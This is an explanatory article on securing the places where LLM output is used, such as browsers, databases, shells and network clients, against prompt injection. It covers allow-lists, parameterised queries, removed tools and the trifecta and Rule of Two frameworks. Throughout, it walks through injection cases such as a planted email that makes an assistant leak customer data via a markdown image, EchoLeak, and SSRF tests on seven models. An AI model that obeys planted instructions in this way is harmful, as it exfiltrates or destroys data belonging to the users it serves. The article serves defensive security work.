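# Securing the places where language-model output is used: allow-lists, parameterised queries, removed tools and safe markdown

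## Why model output is treated as untrusted input

When an application shows a large language model's output only as plain characters, the worst the model can do is write something false or offensive. Most applications do more with the output. A browser turns it into a formatted page, a database runs it as a query, or a mail server sends it out. In an agent (a program in which the model picks the next step), a command line or a network client may act on it. A component that acts on model output is called a sink. A source is a place from which an attacker's text can reach the model, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket.

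Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need access to the application. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party who misleads the model by planting instructions in material that the conversation draws in. The problem dates from 2022. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recalls that his company, Preamble, found it early and called it "command injection", and that Simon Willison independently introduced the name now used. The attacker often wants exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

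### An example: the support assistant

The worked example from here on is an invented support assistant that an online shop runs for its customer service staff. It reads customers' emails, looks up orders in a database, opens web pages and sends mail. Staff talk to it in a browser chat that displays markdown, a simple notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. The model's tools are the functions that the application lets it call, such as "look up order" or "send email".

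Every incoming email is a source, because anyone can write to the shop's support address, and so is every web page the assistant opens. The order database is a less obvious source. It stores delivery notes and gift messages that customers typed, and the model reads them whenever it looks up an order. The private data within reach are customers' names, addresses, order histories and correspondence with the shop, and whatever staff have typed into the chat. The sinks are the staff member's browser, the database, the mail server and the network client that fetches web pages.

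An email can become a network request in four steps:

1. A stranger writes to the support address. Below an ordinary complaint, the email carries text addressed to the assistant.
2. A member of staff asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application joins the request, the chat history and the emails into one long input for the model.
3. The model follows the stranger's text. Its summary includes a markdown image whose web address has another customer's details written into it.
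4. The browser displays the summary. To show an image, a browser has to ask for it at the address given, so it contacts the stranger's server and delivers the details in the process.

The member of staff did not click on anything. An attack that needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product is called a zero-click attack. A real example is the EchoLeak case of 2025. As McHugh recounts, text in an email steered Microsoft's Copilot into disclosing data that it already had permission to read, and a rendered image carried the data out.

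In step 4, the browser behaved as it does on any web page. The mistake was in the application, which passed the model's text to the browser as if it were trusted. A developer can try to prevent step 3, by making the model harder to manipulate, or step 4, by restricting what the browser will load. The argument for putting the firm guarantee at step 4 depends on a difference between language models and older software.

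### The NCSC's argument

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form ends up inside a database command, and the database runs it. SQL injection has a well-established cure, but in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting a similar one for prompt injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

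In SQL, David C points out, an instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, a developer can keep them separate. A parameterised query fixes the command in advance and supplies the values separately, so the engine can never treat a value as a command. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection can be.

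Developers try to mark off untrusted text with delimiters, role labels or special markers. These help somewhat, but the model processes them as text along with everything else. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that crafted content can weaken or bypass them for this reason. Teaching slides from UT Austin similarly point out that an agent receives the user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens.

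Before a language model processes a token, an embedding function converts it into a vector, a list of numbers. Current models map instructions and data into the same vector space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between control and data. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in future designs that enforce this separation. It also does not rule out making failures very rare, which is the possibility that defenders of model training base their argument on.

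David C's own recommendation starts from an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The stranger in the example cannot query the shop's order database, but the assistant can, and the stranger can write to the assistant. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer should assume that it will be confused and limit the consequences. He equates the potential damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He favours deterministic protections, meaning ordinary code that gives the same result for the same action every time. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

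He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes text from that party. Applied strictly, this would keep the support assistant from answering customers, because it has to consult the order database to do so. A workable reading is that, while a customer's email is in its input, the assistant may look up only that customer's orders.

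### OpenAI's source-sink framing

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reaches a similar design through source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Harm occurs when untrusted content leads to an action such as following a link or sending information to a third party. The support assistant has to read strangers' mail, so the shop cannot remove the sources and must put most of its work into the sinks, which it can freely change.

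OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie or even make threats, so it does not rely on the worker's judgement alone. Deterministic systems cap the refunds that one customer can receive and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same position would have, and to build those. ChatGPT has a mechanism called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information learned in a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

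The comparison with human clerks understates the risk in one respect. A swindler has to deceive clerks one at a time, while a single planted text, as McHugh observes, can compromise every system that takes it in. OpenAI and the NCSC disagree about how good step 3 can get, but both recommend constraints on step 4. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does, though it grants that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. The NCSC's David C sees a flaw in the technology itself.

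### How much the model can stop by itself

The opposing view is that model-side defences are now good enough to provide most of the protection, and there is real evidence for it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) sorts many of these defences into two families. One strengthens the boundary between instructions and data, either by transforming untrusted text so that it cannot be mistaken for an instruction or by training the model to keep the two separate. The other filters the text before it reaches the model.

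In the training that *SecPO* (2026) describes, the defender plants simulated injections in the data portion of sample inputs and pairs each input with two responses. The desirable response follows the trusted prompt and is generated by running the undefended model on the clean input. The undesirable response follows the planted instruction. Training on many of these pairs teaches the model to take instructions only from the trusted prompt.

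According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called that company's Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers did not succeed once in 129 browser scenarios.

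Anthropic obtained that last result with two protective layers switched on. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these layers, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The second layer sits between the model and its sinks, so the best model-side result partly reflects a control outside the model.

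Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 3% for these values. The measured figure is lower, probably because successes are concentrated in a few scenarios where retrying soon works, while in most scenarios it gains the attacker nothing. A shop cannot know in advance whether its own assistant is one of the few.

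Despite its 99.79%, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not consistent enough to support a ranking. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's chart shows 20.0% within 15 attempts and OpenAI's shows 27.0%. All these rates are for deliberate attacks, and a far smaller share of ordinary emails will cause trouble, but someone attacking the support assistant can send another email tomorrow for free.

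Resistance to hidden commands also varies by model. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models in some tests against adaptive attackers, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it resisted less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A team that switches to a cheaper model may therefore weaken its defences without changing its code.

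Input filters also struggle with well-made injections. OpenAI argues that recognising one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. It cites a 2025 attack, written like a routine office email, that worked half the time in testing. Lists of forbidden phrases are even less effective because, as David C says, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

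### Why a rule in code is different

Suppose the assistant's "send email" tool accepts only the address on file for the customer whose case is open. If the model is deceived into requesting any other address, the code rejects the request, however it is worded and however often it is repeated. This protection stays the same if the model is replaced. A reviewer can also read and test the rule, which isn't possible with a model's tendency to refuse such requests.

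*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with experiments in which every defence that relied on the model broke under extended testing. The only defence that held throughout was ordinary code that scanned each response for the secret before delivery. The paper attributes this to the filter having a finite, well-defined output to check, whereas input-side defences face unlimited variety. The result is narrow, because the filter knew which secret to look for. A customer's address, paraphrased or split across two sentences, would be much harder to catch, so limiting where data can go is usually a sounder fix than searching for the data itself.

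Rules in code also fail. The EchoLeak attack got past a browser rule that listed permitted addresses, because one of them belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request. But the rule's owner could find that gap and close it for every wording of the attack, whereas no single line of code can be corrected to remove a model's 0.2% failure rate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that defences relying on the model to judge intent are probabilistic, so deterministic controls should constrain what it can do after it has generated its text. Model-side defences are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the rule and slow the attacker down. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, which may reveal someone still refining an attack.

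### What a fix at the sink cannot do

These controls do not stop the model from being misled or ensure that its answers are true. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications, and of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The resulting favourable score is harmless to the browser that displays it, and no rule about addresses or queries will block it. McHugh mentions a malware sample with a planted instruction meant to obtain a clean verdict from an AI analyst, an attack that needs no outgoing connection. Criminals have begun to target email assistants too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate the human reader and the AI assistant at once.

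In the shop, a deceived assistant could tell staff in plain text, with no link or image, that a fraudulent refund claim is valid, even if every sink worked correctly. Staff can guard against this by checking the claim against the order record, and a refund limit keeps the loss small when nobody checks.

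## Listing where output goes and choosing a fix for each place

The support assistant's browser, database, mail server and network client appear in its design, so a team is unlikely to leave them off a list of sinks. Output also passes through features that few people think of as part of the AI, such as a log viewer or a spreadsheet export, and an attacker needs only one that the team overlooked.

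### Following every path

A developer starts at each place in the code that calls the model and follows the response until a program displays it, runs it or sends it elsewhere. If a program stores the response, the developer continues from each place that later reads the stored copy. The developer also works backwards from dangerous operations, such as starting a command or opening a network connection, to see whether model output can reach them.

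Tool arguments, the values that the model fills in when it calls a tool, are easy to underestimate because users rarely see them and a tool's name may not reveal what happens to them. Many tools now come from programs called MCP servers, which connect to models through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a charting server that passed an argument straight to a function that runs text as code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, catalogued 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers and found web, database, file and terminal access in many different kinds of server, so a team can't skip a tool just because it belongs to, say, an office program.

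Many chat applications display an answer while the model is still producing it. A check that waits for the complete answer runs too late, because the browser may already have loaded an image from the first half. When someone pastes an answer into a messaging program, the program may contact each linked address to build a preview, which can leak data just as the planted image did. A spreadsheet program may read an exported cell as a formula. A template or the recipient's mail program can treat part of a generated email as code or formatting.

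Logs can be sinks too, because terminals interpret ANSI escape codes, character sequences that move the cursor or change colours. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* builds on Leon Derczynski's finding that language models can output these codes. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that they can clear the screen, create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code. The attack would affect a developer reading the log, perhaps days later. According to the GCVE vulnerability database, the logging library tracing-subscriber had this flaw until version 0.3.20, which escapes the control characters before printing.

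An email can cause the assistant to call a tool even if none of the email's words appear in the arguments, so tracing copied text is not enough. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents an auditing program that tracks this kind of influence as well as copied content. Scanners also have deliberate gaps. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looks for flaws in MCP servers, excludes tools designed to run arbitrary commands, but these tools belong near the top of an inventory.

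### What to record for each path

For each path, the developer records what interprets the text, what authority the interpreter has, and whether anyone sees the text before it takes effect. Several interpreters may process the text in turn, and the record should name them all. The authority might be a database account, a staff member's login, or a server's position inside the company network. Seeing the summary with the planted image does not count as a check, because the effect has already happened by then.

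*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates why a sink's name is a poor basis for judging its risk. It compares three tools that contain the same command-running operation. The first passes the agent's input to the operation, the second overwrites that input with a constant, and the third checks it against an allow-list, a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused. A search for the operation alone would not distinguish them.

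Cui then ran an analysis program over 67 repositories of agent code, and in under an hour it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It could trace an input to 41% of them and found signs of a guard at 13%. The remaining 87% are not necessarily open to attack, since the search was deliberately broad and the program may miss some guards. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours and found that 20 were guarded, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. A program like this produces a first list quickly, but it does not work out which permissions an application has once installed, so someone who knows the installation has to fill in the authority column.

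### Old flaws with a new route to them

Most of the flaws on such a list are older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call the pattern LLM2X, where X stands for a classic web flaw. The attacker influences the model, the model produces a query, a web address or formatted text, and a conventional component trusts that output. The weakness usually exists already, and the model acts as a confused deputy that carries the attack to it.

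| Sink | Classic flaw | What goes wrong | Suitable fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs inside a page the user trusts | Encode the text, or render only a short list of safe formatting elements |
| Database | SQL injection | Text meant as a value becomes part of a command | Parameterised query |
| Shell | Command injection | Text meant as an argument starts another command | Call a fixed program directly, with separate arguments |
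| File system | Path traversal | A file name leads outside the intended folder | Let the application choose the path, and check where it ends up |
| Network client | Server-side request forgery | A server contacts an address chosen by the attacker, often an internal one | Let the application build the address, and allow-list destinations |
| Template engine | Template injection | The engine runs expressions found in the text | Fixed template, with the output inserted as a value |
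| XML parser | External entity injection | A document makes the parser load a file or address | Switch off external entities and document type definitions |
| Terminal | Escape-sequence injection | Control codes alter the display or worse | Escape control characters |

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) adds programs that rebuild objects from saved data, which may run code hidden in that data.

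Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rely on documented cases for five of their eight variants. In DeepSeek's chat, a researcher got the model to decode a disguised script, and the page ran it with access to the user's login token. Another application passed the model's response to a template engine as the template itself. An MCP server for Amazon's cloud services had a command injection flaw that an attacker could reach by planting text in a code repository, without connecting to the server.

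Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take their SQL case from earlier experiments by Pedro and colleagues. A chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so the chatbot turned a plain-language request for the contents of the user table into a working query. A planted database record also made the chatbot tell later visitors that there were no job postings. Instructing the chatbot to refuse destructive commands did not stop it from running them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, but they did not try to refine their prompts. The remaining three variants are scenarios they constructed by analogy: external entities, server-side request forgery, and forged browser requests that write false entries into an assistant's memory. Of these, they tested only server-side request forgery.

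In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined frameworks, the libraries on which developers build applications around a model. Some had functions that prompted the model to write code to answer a question and then ran whatever came back. An attacker who steered the model could therefore run code on someone else's server, which is known as remote code execution (RCE). The researchers found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, 19 of them RCE. They then attacked 51 applications that looked vulnerable and succeeded against 17, using RCE in 16 cases and SQL injection in one. Applications inherit such flaws from their libraries, so the inventory has to follow output into library functions as well as the team's own code.

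### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, covers these flaws in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It makes seven recommendations:

- Treat the model like any other user, and validate what it sends to backend functions.
- Follow OWASP's general verification standard for validating and sanitising input.
- Encode output before returning it to users.
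- Choose the encoding according to where the output will go.
- Use parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output.
- Set a strict Content Security Policy, a browser rule that says which addresses a page may load resources from.
- Log and monitor outputs for unusual patterns.

Encoding rewrites the characters that have a special meaning for the receiving program, so that it treats them as ordinary text. In a web page, a less-than sign can open a tag, and encoding replaces it with a code that displays the sign. The right encoding depends on the destination, and one made for web pages gives no protection in a database query or a shell. Encoding works best at the last moment, in the component that passes the text to its destination. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that escaping, a form of encoding, works for SQL because a well-defined parser reads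 it. Language models have no such parser, so escaping cannot do the same for prompts. Encoding also doesn't change what a text means, so an encoded link to an attacker's site still leads there.

The OWASP entry gives less specific advice for other destinations. It mentions shell commands, file paths, email templates and server-side request forgery, but recommends only general validation and encoding for them. It does not discuss streamed text, exports or link previews. Its advice to parameterise database queries also doesn't cover one of its own scenarios, in which a user asks the model for a query that deletes every table and the model writes the whole command. Parameterisation can't prevent this because no part of the command is fixed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to run model output automatically and not to execute model-written SQL directly.

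OWASP's August 2026 edition renumbers the entry as LLM10:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry now covers terminals that interpret escape codes and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Respan (2026) notes that the separate entry on disclosure includes tool arguments, reasoning traces, logs and telemetry as channels through which private data can leak. An inventory based only on the 2025 text could miss all of these.

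### One fetching tool, seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery on TicketOracle, a concert-ticket application they built for the test. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted only local connections, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders could not. In April 2026 they ran each attack ten times against each of seven models.

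Four attacks came through the chat. They probed for open ports (the numbered channels through which a machine's services accept connections), read private user records, deleted data, and triggered an action that returned no visible response. A fifth attack hid its instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. For some tests, the researchers strengthened the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with an allow-list of addresses and an order to refuse everything else. The table gives successes out of ten.

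| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Deletion | Blind action | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, strengthened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
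| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the strengthened prompt, the number of successful chat attacks fell from 143 of 280 to none. The planted review still worked against Llama every time, and its successes rose from 6 to 10. However, the researchers had also added text to the review claiming that the allow-list had been extended, to get around the list, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the prompt.

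The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but rest on few trials. An attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The trials were also not independent, because all ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals grew shorter as it went on. The other counts may be too low. Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user, even though a deletion does harm whether or not the assistant reports it.

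In the researchers' set-up, the allow-list was part of the prompt, so the model had to apply it. This conflicts with their statement that the list catches bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. A list enforced in code would have rejected the address in the planted review regardless of the review's content. The researchers recommend enforcing the list in code and adding network rules that block internal destinations, but they did not measure the effect of either. The argument for these controls is based on how they work, and the Llama result is evidence of what can happen without them.

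### An order of preference

Where several fixes would work, the best is usually the one that leaves the fewest things to get right afterwards. The first choice is therefore to remove the sink, followed by fixing its structure in advance, allow-listing its values, encoding the text and, as a last resort, asking a person.

If TicketOracle's customers could manage without live event data, the developer could delete the tool that fetches it, and no attack could then use that tool, however it was worded. (OWASP covers surplus tools and permissions under a separate heading, excessive agency.) If customers need the data, the tool can take an event number instead of an address, and the application can build the address itself, so the model has no way to request the administrative interface.

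Some tools must accept an address. An allow-list can restrict which addresses they accept, but someone must keep the list short and make sure the checking code and the network client interpret every address the same way. A list of addresses to refuse is weaker still. Shi and colleagues describe a patch that made Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to markdown, reject private network addresses. The patch was later shown to be insufficient.

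Encoding ranks lower because it suits free text, which has no list of acceptable values, and because a developer must choose the right encoding for each destination. Human approval ranks last because people approve things they have not read closely and may not see the part that matters.

Shi and colleagues would rely more on the model. They consider code patches piecemeal and expensive, and propose adding security guidance to tool descriptions and having the model review each call before making it. On 792 malicious prompts, this cut the attack success rate to 0.13%, so it is a sensible stopgap for a server that someone else maintains and has been slow to fix. A team that owns the code can often replace an address with an event number in an afternoon, which leaves no residual attack success rate.

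### A case where the order fails

One case in the LLM2X study was a shop's public chatbot that took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function didn't check whether the person asking owned the order. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could go through them and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference.

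Working through the fixes in order of preference does not help much here. Removing the lookup would stop the leak, but the chatbot could no longer answer order enquiries. The structure is already sound because the model supplies only an order number, but a parameterised query would still return the wrong person's order. An allow-list of valid order numbers would include every customer's. Encoding the output would not stop the stolen address from being displayed. A human approver would see what looked like an ordinary order enquiry.

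The function needs a permission check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application search only among the objects the current user may see. The order of preference ranks ways of controlling text, but the text here was harmless. The authority column therefore has to be settled before the order is applied to whatever remains.

The support assistant needs a tighter check than the public chatbot did. Its users are staff, who may look at any order, so a check on the user's permissions would always pass. The check has to limit access according to the open case instead.

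### The support assistant's inventory

Applied to the invented shop, the procedure gives eight rows.

| Path | Interpreter | Authority used | Seen first? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, including streamed text | Staff member's browser | Staff member's login | No, images load on display | Safe formatting only; allow-list of image addresses |
| "Look up order" argument | Database | Assistant's database account | No | Only the open case's customer; fixed query with a bound value |
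| "Open web page" argument | Network client | Server's place in the shop's network | No | Remove the tool if staff can manage without it; otherwise allow-list destinations |
| "Send email" recipient | Mail server | Shop's mail account | No | Code fills in the address on file |
| Email body | Customer's mail program | Shop's name | Yes, if staff approve drafts | Plain text; a member of staff reads it |
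| Logs | Developer's terminal | Developer's login | No | Escape control characters |
| Export of case summaries | Spreadsheet program | Whoever opens the file | No | Write every cell as text |
| Answer pasted into staff messaging | Link-preview service | Messaging company's servers | No, previews load by themselves | Turn previews off |

The chat answer and the web page tool should be secured first, because either can send a customer's details to a stranger without anyone clicking a link. For the email body, human review helps more than the technical fix, which keeps scripts out of the customer's mail program but does not check whether a promised refund is due.

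## Removing tools and permissions the task does not need

The shop's first job after the inventory is to shorten it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines surplus access as a weakness in its own right, one that lets an application take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. A delete command does the same damage whether the model invented it by mistake or an attacker steered the model into producing it.

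OWASP traces the flaw it calls excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and one of its examples has all three. An assistant that only needs to summarise mail uses a plugin that can also send it. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that can only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

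Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 security risks for LLM applications, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

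### From logs to a shorter list

The developer compares the tools the application offers the model with the tools the model has called, according to the logs. The list of offered tools should come from the running application, because libraries and MCP servers add tools that nobody asked for. OWASP mentions a plugin that a team tried during development, replaced with a better one and left connected. The logs should cover enough time to include rare jobs, such as a product recall. A logged call may have been a mistake or an attack, so someone who knows the work has to check what the calls were for before concluding that the task needs the tool.

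To remove a tool, the developer stops offering it to the model, makes the application reject any call to it, and revokes its password or key. If the developer only instructs the model in the prompt not to use the tool, the model can still call it.

The logs also record arguments, which show how much of a broad tool people use. If nearly all of the support assistant's emails answer the customer whose case is open, a "reply to this customer" tool can replace "send email". The model supplies only the text, and the code fills in the address. OWASP gives the example of an application that writes a file through a tool that can run any shell command. A tool that only writes files would do the same job and could do far less harm. Narrow tools take longer to build, and each new job may need another one, which is probably why so many teams start with broad ones.

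A tool's credentials can also grant too much access, because it often logs in through a shared account that can see every user's data. OWASP recommends that the tool use the identity of the person making the request, with the minimum access needed, for example through OAuth, a standard that lets people grant an application limited access without sharing a password. The receiving system can then refuse anything that person could not do directly. It should check every request itself, a principle known as complete mediation. If one agent passes work to another, the system still has to check the original person's permissions. Otherwise, a clerk who is not allowed to approve refunds could get one approved by asking a support agent that delegates to a finance agent with wider rights.

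The remaining tools should be read-only where possible, with mail access that cannot send or delete and a database account that cannot write. This protects the data from changes but doesn't keep it private. Even a tool that can only open web pages can send a customer's details to whoever runs the site, by including them in the address it requests.

### The lethal trifecta

Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out through the external channel. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing, so the rule allows an agent to have any two.

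One tool can combine untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes). Private material leaked through those pull requests. More often, a user creates this combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom knows what else is connected.

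Willison considers the external channel the easiest part to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported vulnerabilities in it. Keeping out untrusted content is harder. In 2025 the security firm Zenity demonstrated that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak secret keys, and Cursor's maker advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content. Willison objects that attackers have too many ways to insert text. The advice is useless for a help desk, which is meant to receive tickets from strangers.

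The trifecta is too loose for some purposes because it covers only data theft. An agent with no external channel could still delete every order in the shop's database. Taken literally, the trifecta is also too strict for a support assistant, which has to read strangers' mail, consult orders and send answers. A team that needs all three capabilities can restrict one of them, for instance by fixing the recipient of each email, but its protection then depends on how well that restriction works.

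### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions that do damage without leaking anything. An agent may have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a stored record. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta modelled the rule on one that Google's Chromium browser project adopted in 2019. Chromium's rule lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025).

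Meta illustrates each permitted pair with a hypothetical agent.

| Properties kept | Example | Control on the third property |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input, private data | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A person confirms every booking or payment; the assistant opens only addresses returned by trusted sources |
| Untrustworthy input, external action | Research assistant that browses freely | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logins, and the assistant sees little private information |
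| Private data, external action | Coding agent inside a company | Filters admit only material from known authors, and people review exceptions |

An agent may also change which pair of capabilities it has during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the attacker's text may still be in the model's input when the private data arrive.

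Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule because it covers more than data theft, but warns that any state change untrustworthy input can trigger is a risk. The rule lets an agent both process untrustworthy input and change state, so an agent without access to private data could still fill a public forum with spam. After readers objected, Meta's team revised a diagram that had labelled some pairs of capabilities safe, and described the rule as a minimum.

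The controls in the table's last column are also a weak point. Meta treats the travel assistant as lacking the third property even though it can still make bookings once a person confirms them, and acknowledges that users may confirm blindly. Meta would also let an email agent write to trusted recipients without approval. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a tool of this kind, which could send mail only to the user's own inbox. Willison described in May 2026 how these messages could contain external images. Although the recipient was trusted, the program that displayed a message loaded its images when the user opened it, which sent data to an attacker's server, potentially including links that gave access to the user's files.

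Meta doesn't specify whether its rule counts an agent's own memory as state. In the trifecta article, Willison quotes a Google paper's warning that a planted instruction stored in memory could influence later, unrelated sessions. If memory doesn't count, an agent could store an instruction in one session and act on it in the next while both sessions obey the rule.

Some useful agents cannot meet the rule. Meta concedes that the rule works poorly for background processes, because nobody is there to approve anything. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them, but the decision would then again depend on a model that an attacker might deceive.

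### Choosing tools before the agent reads anything

A developer who applies either rule decides once which tools an agent has. The application can also decide for each task, as long as it does so before the model reads text from outsiders. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version of this, called a tool filter, on a benchmark that combines 97 office, banking and travel tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. The model first picks the tools it needs for the user's request, and only these remain available. If the user asks for a summary of their mail, the model keeps the tool that reads mail and loses the one that sends it.

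With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases, whereas the researchers' main attack had succeeded up to 47.7% of the time without defences. The filter worked well because many of the tasks required only reading, while the attacks required writing or sending.

Normal use suffered little. Without an attack or a defence, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks. Many of the defences tested alongside the filter increased that share, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions, although a detector that stopped the agent when it found suspicious text reduced it considerably. Under attack, task completion fell by 15–20% with every defence, including the filter, so an attacker who cannot steal anything can still disrupt the user's tasks.

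The model is long out of date, and the attacks were written in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to optimise the wording of attacks on ten defences. Better wording cannot restore a tool that a filter has withheld, but it still helps an attacker who needs only the remaining tools.

### When the task itself needs the dangerous tool

When a member of staff asks the assistant to answer an email, the filter has to keep the tool for sending email, and an attacker can try to misuse that tool by planting text in the email. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools required for the task were also sufficient for the attack. An attack that always deceived the model would therefore succeed in about that share of cases, even if the filter kept only the tools the task required.

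The filter also fails if the agent cannot determine in advance which tools it will need, as when a user asks it to carry out the jobs listed in an email. Long sessions are also vulnerable because an attacker can plant an instruction for the model to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. Debenedetti and colleagues mention an attack that needs no extra tool, in which a hotel's listing contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel.

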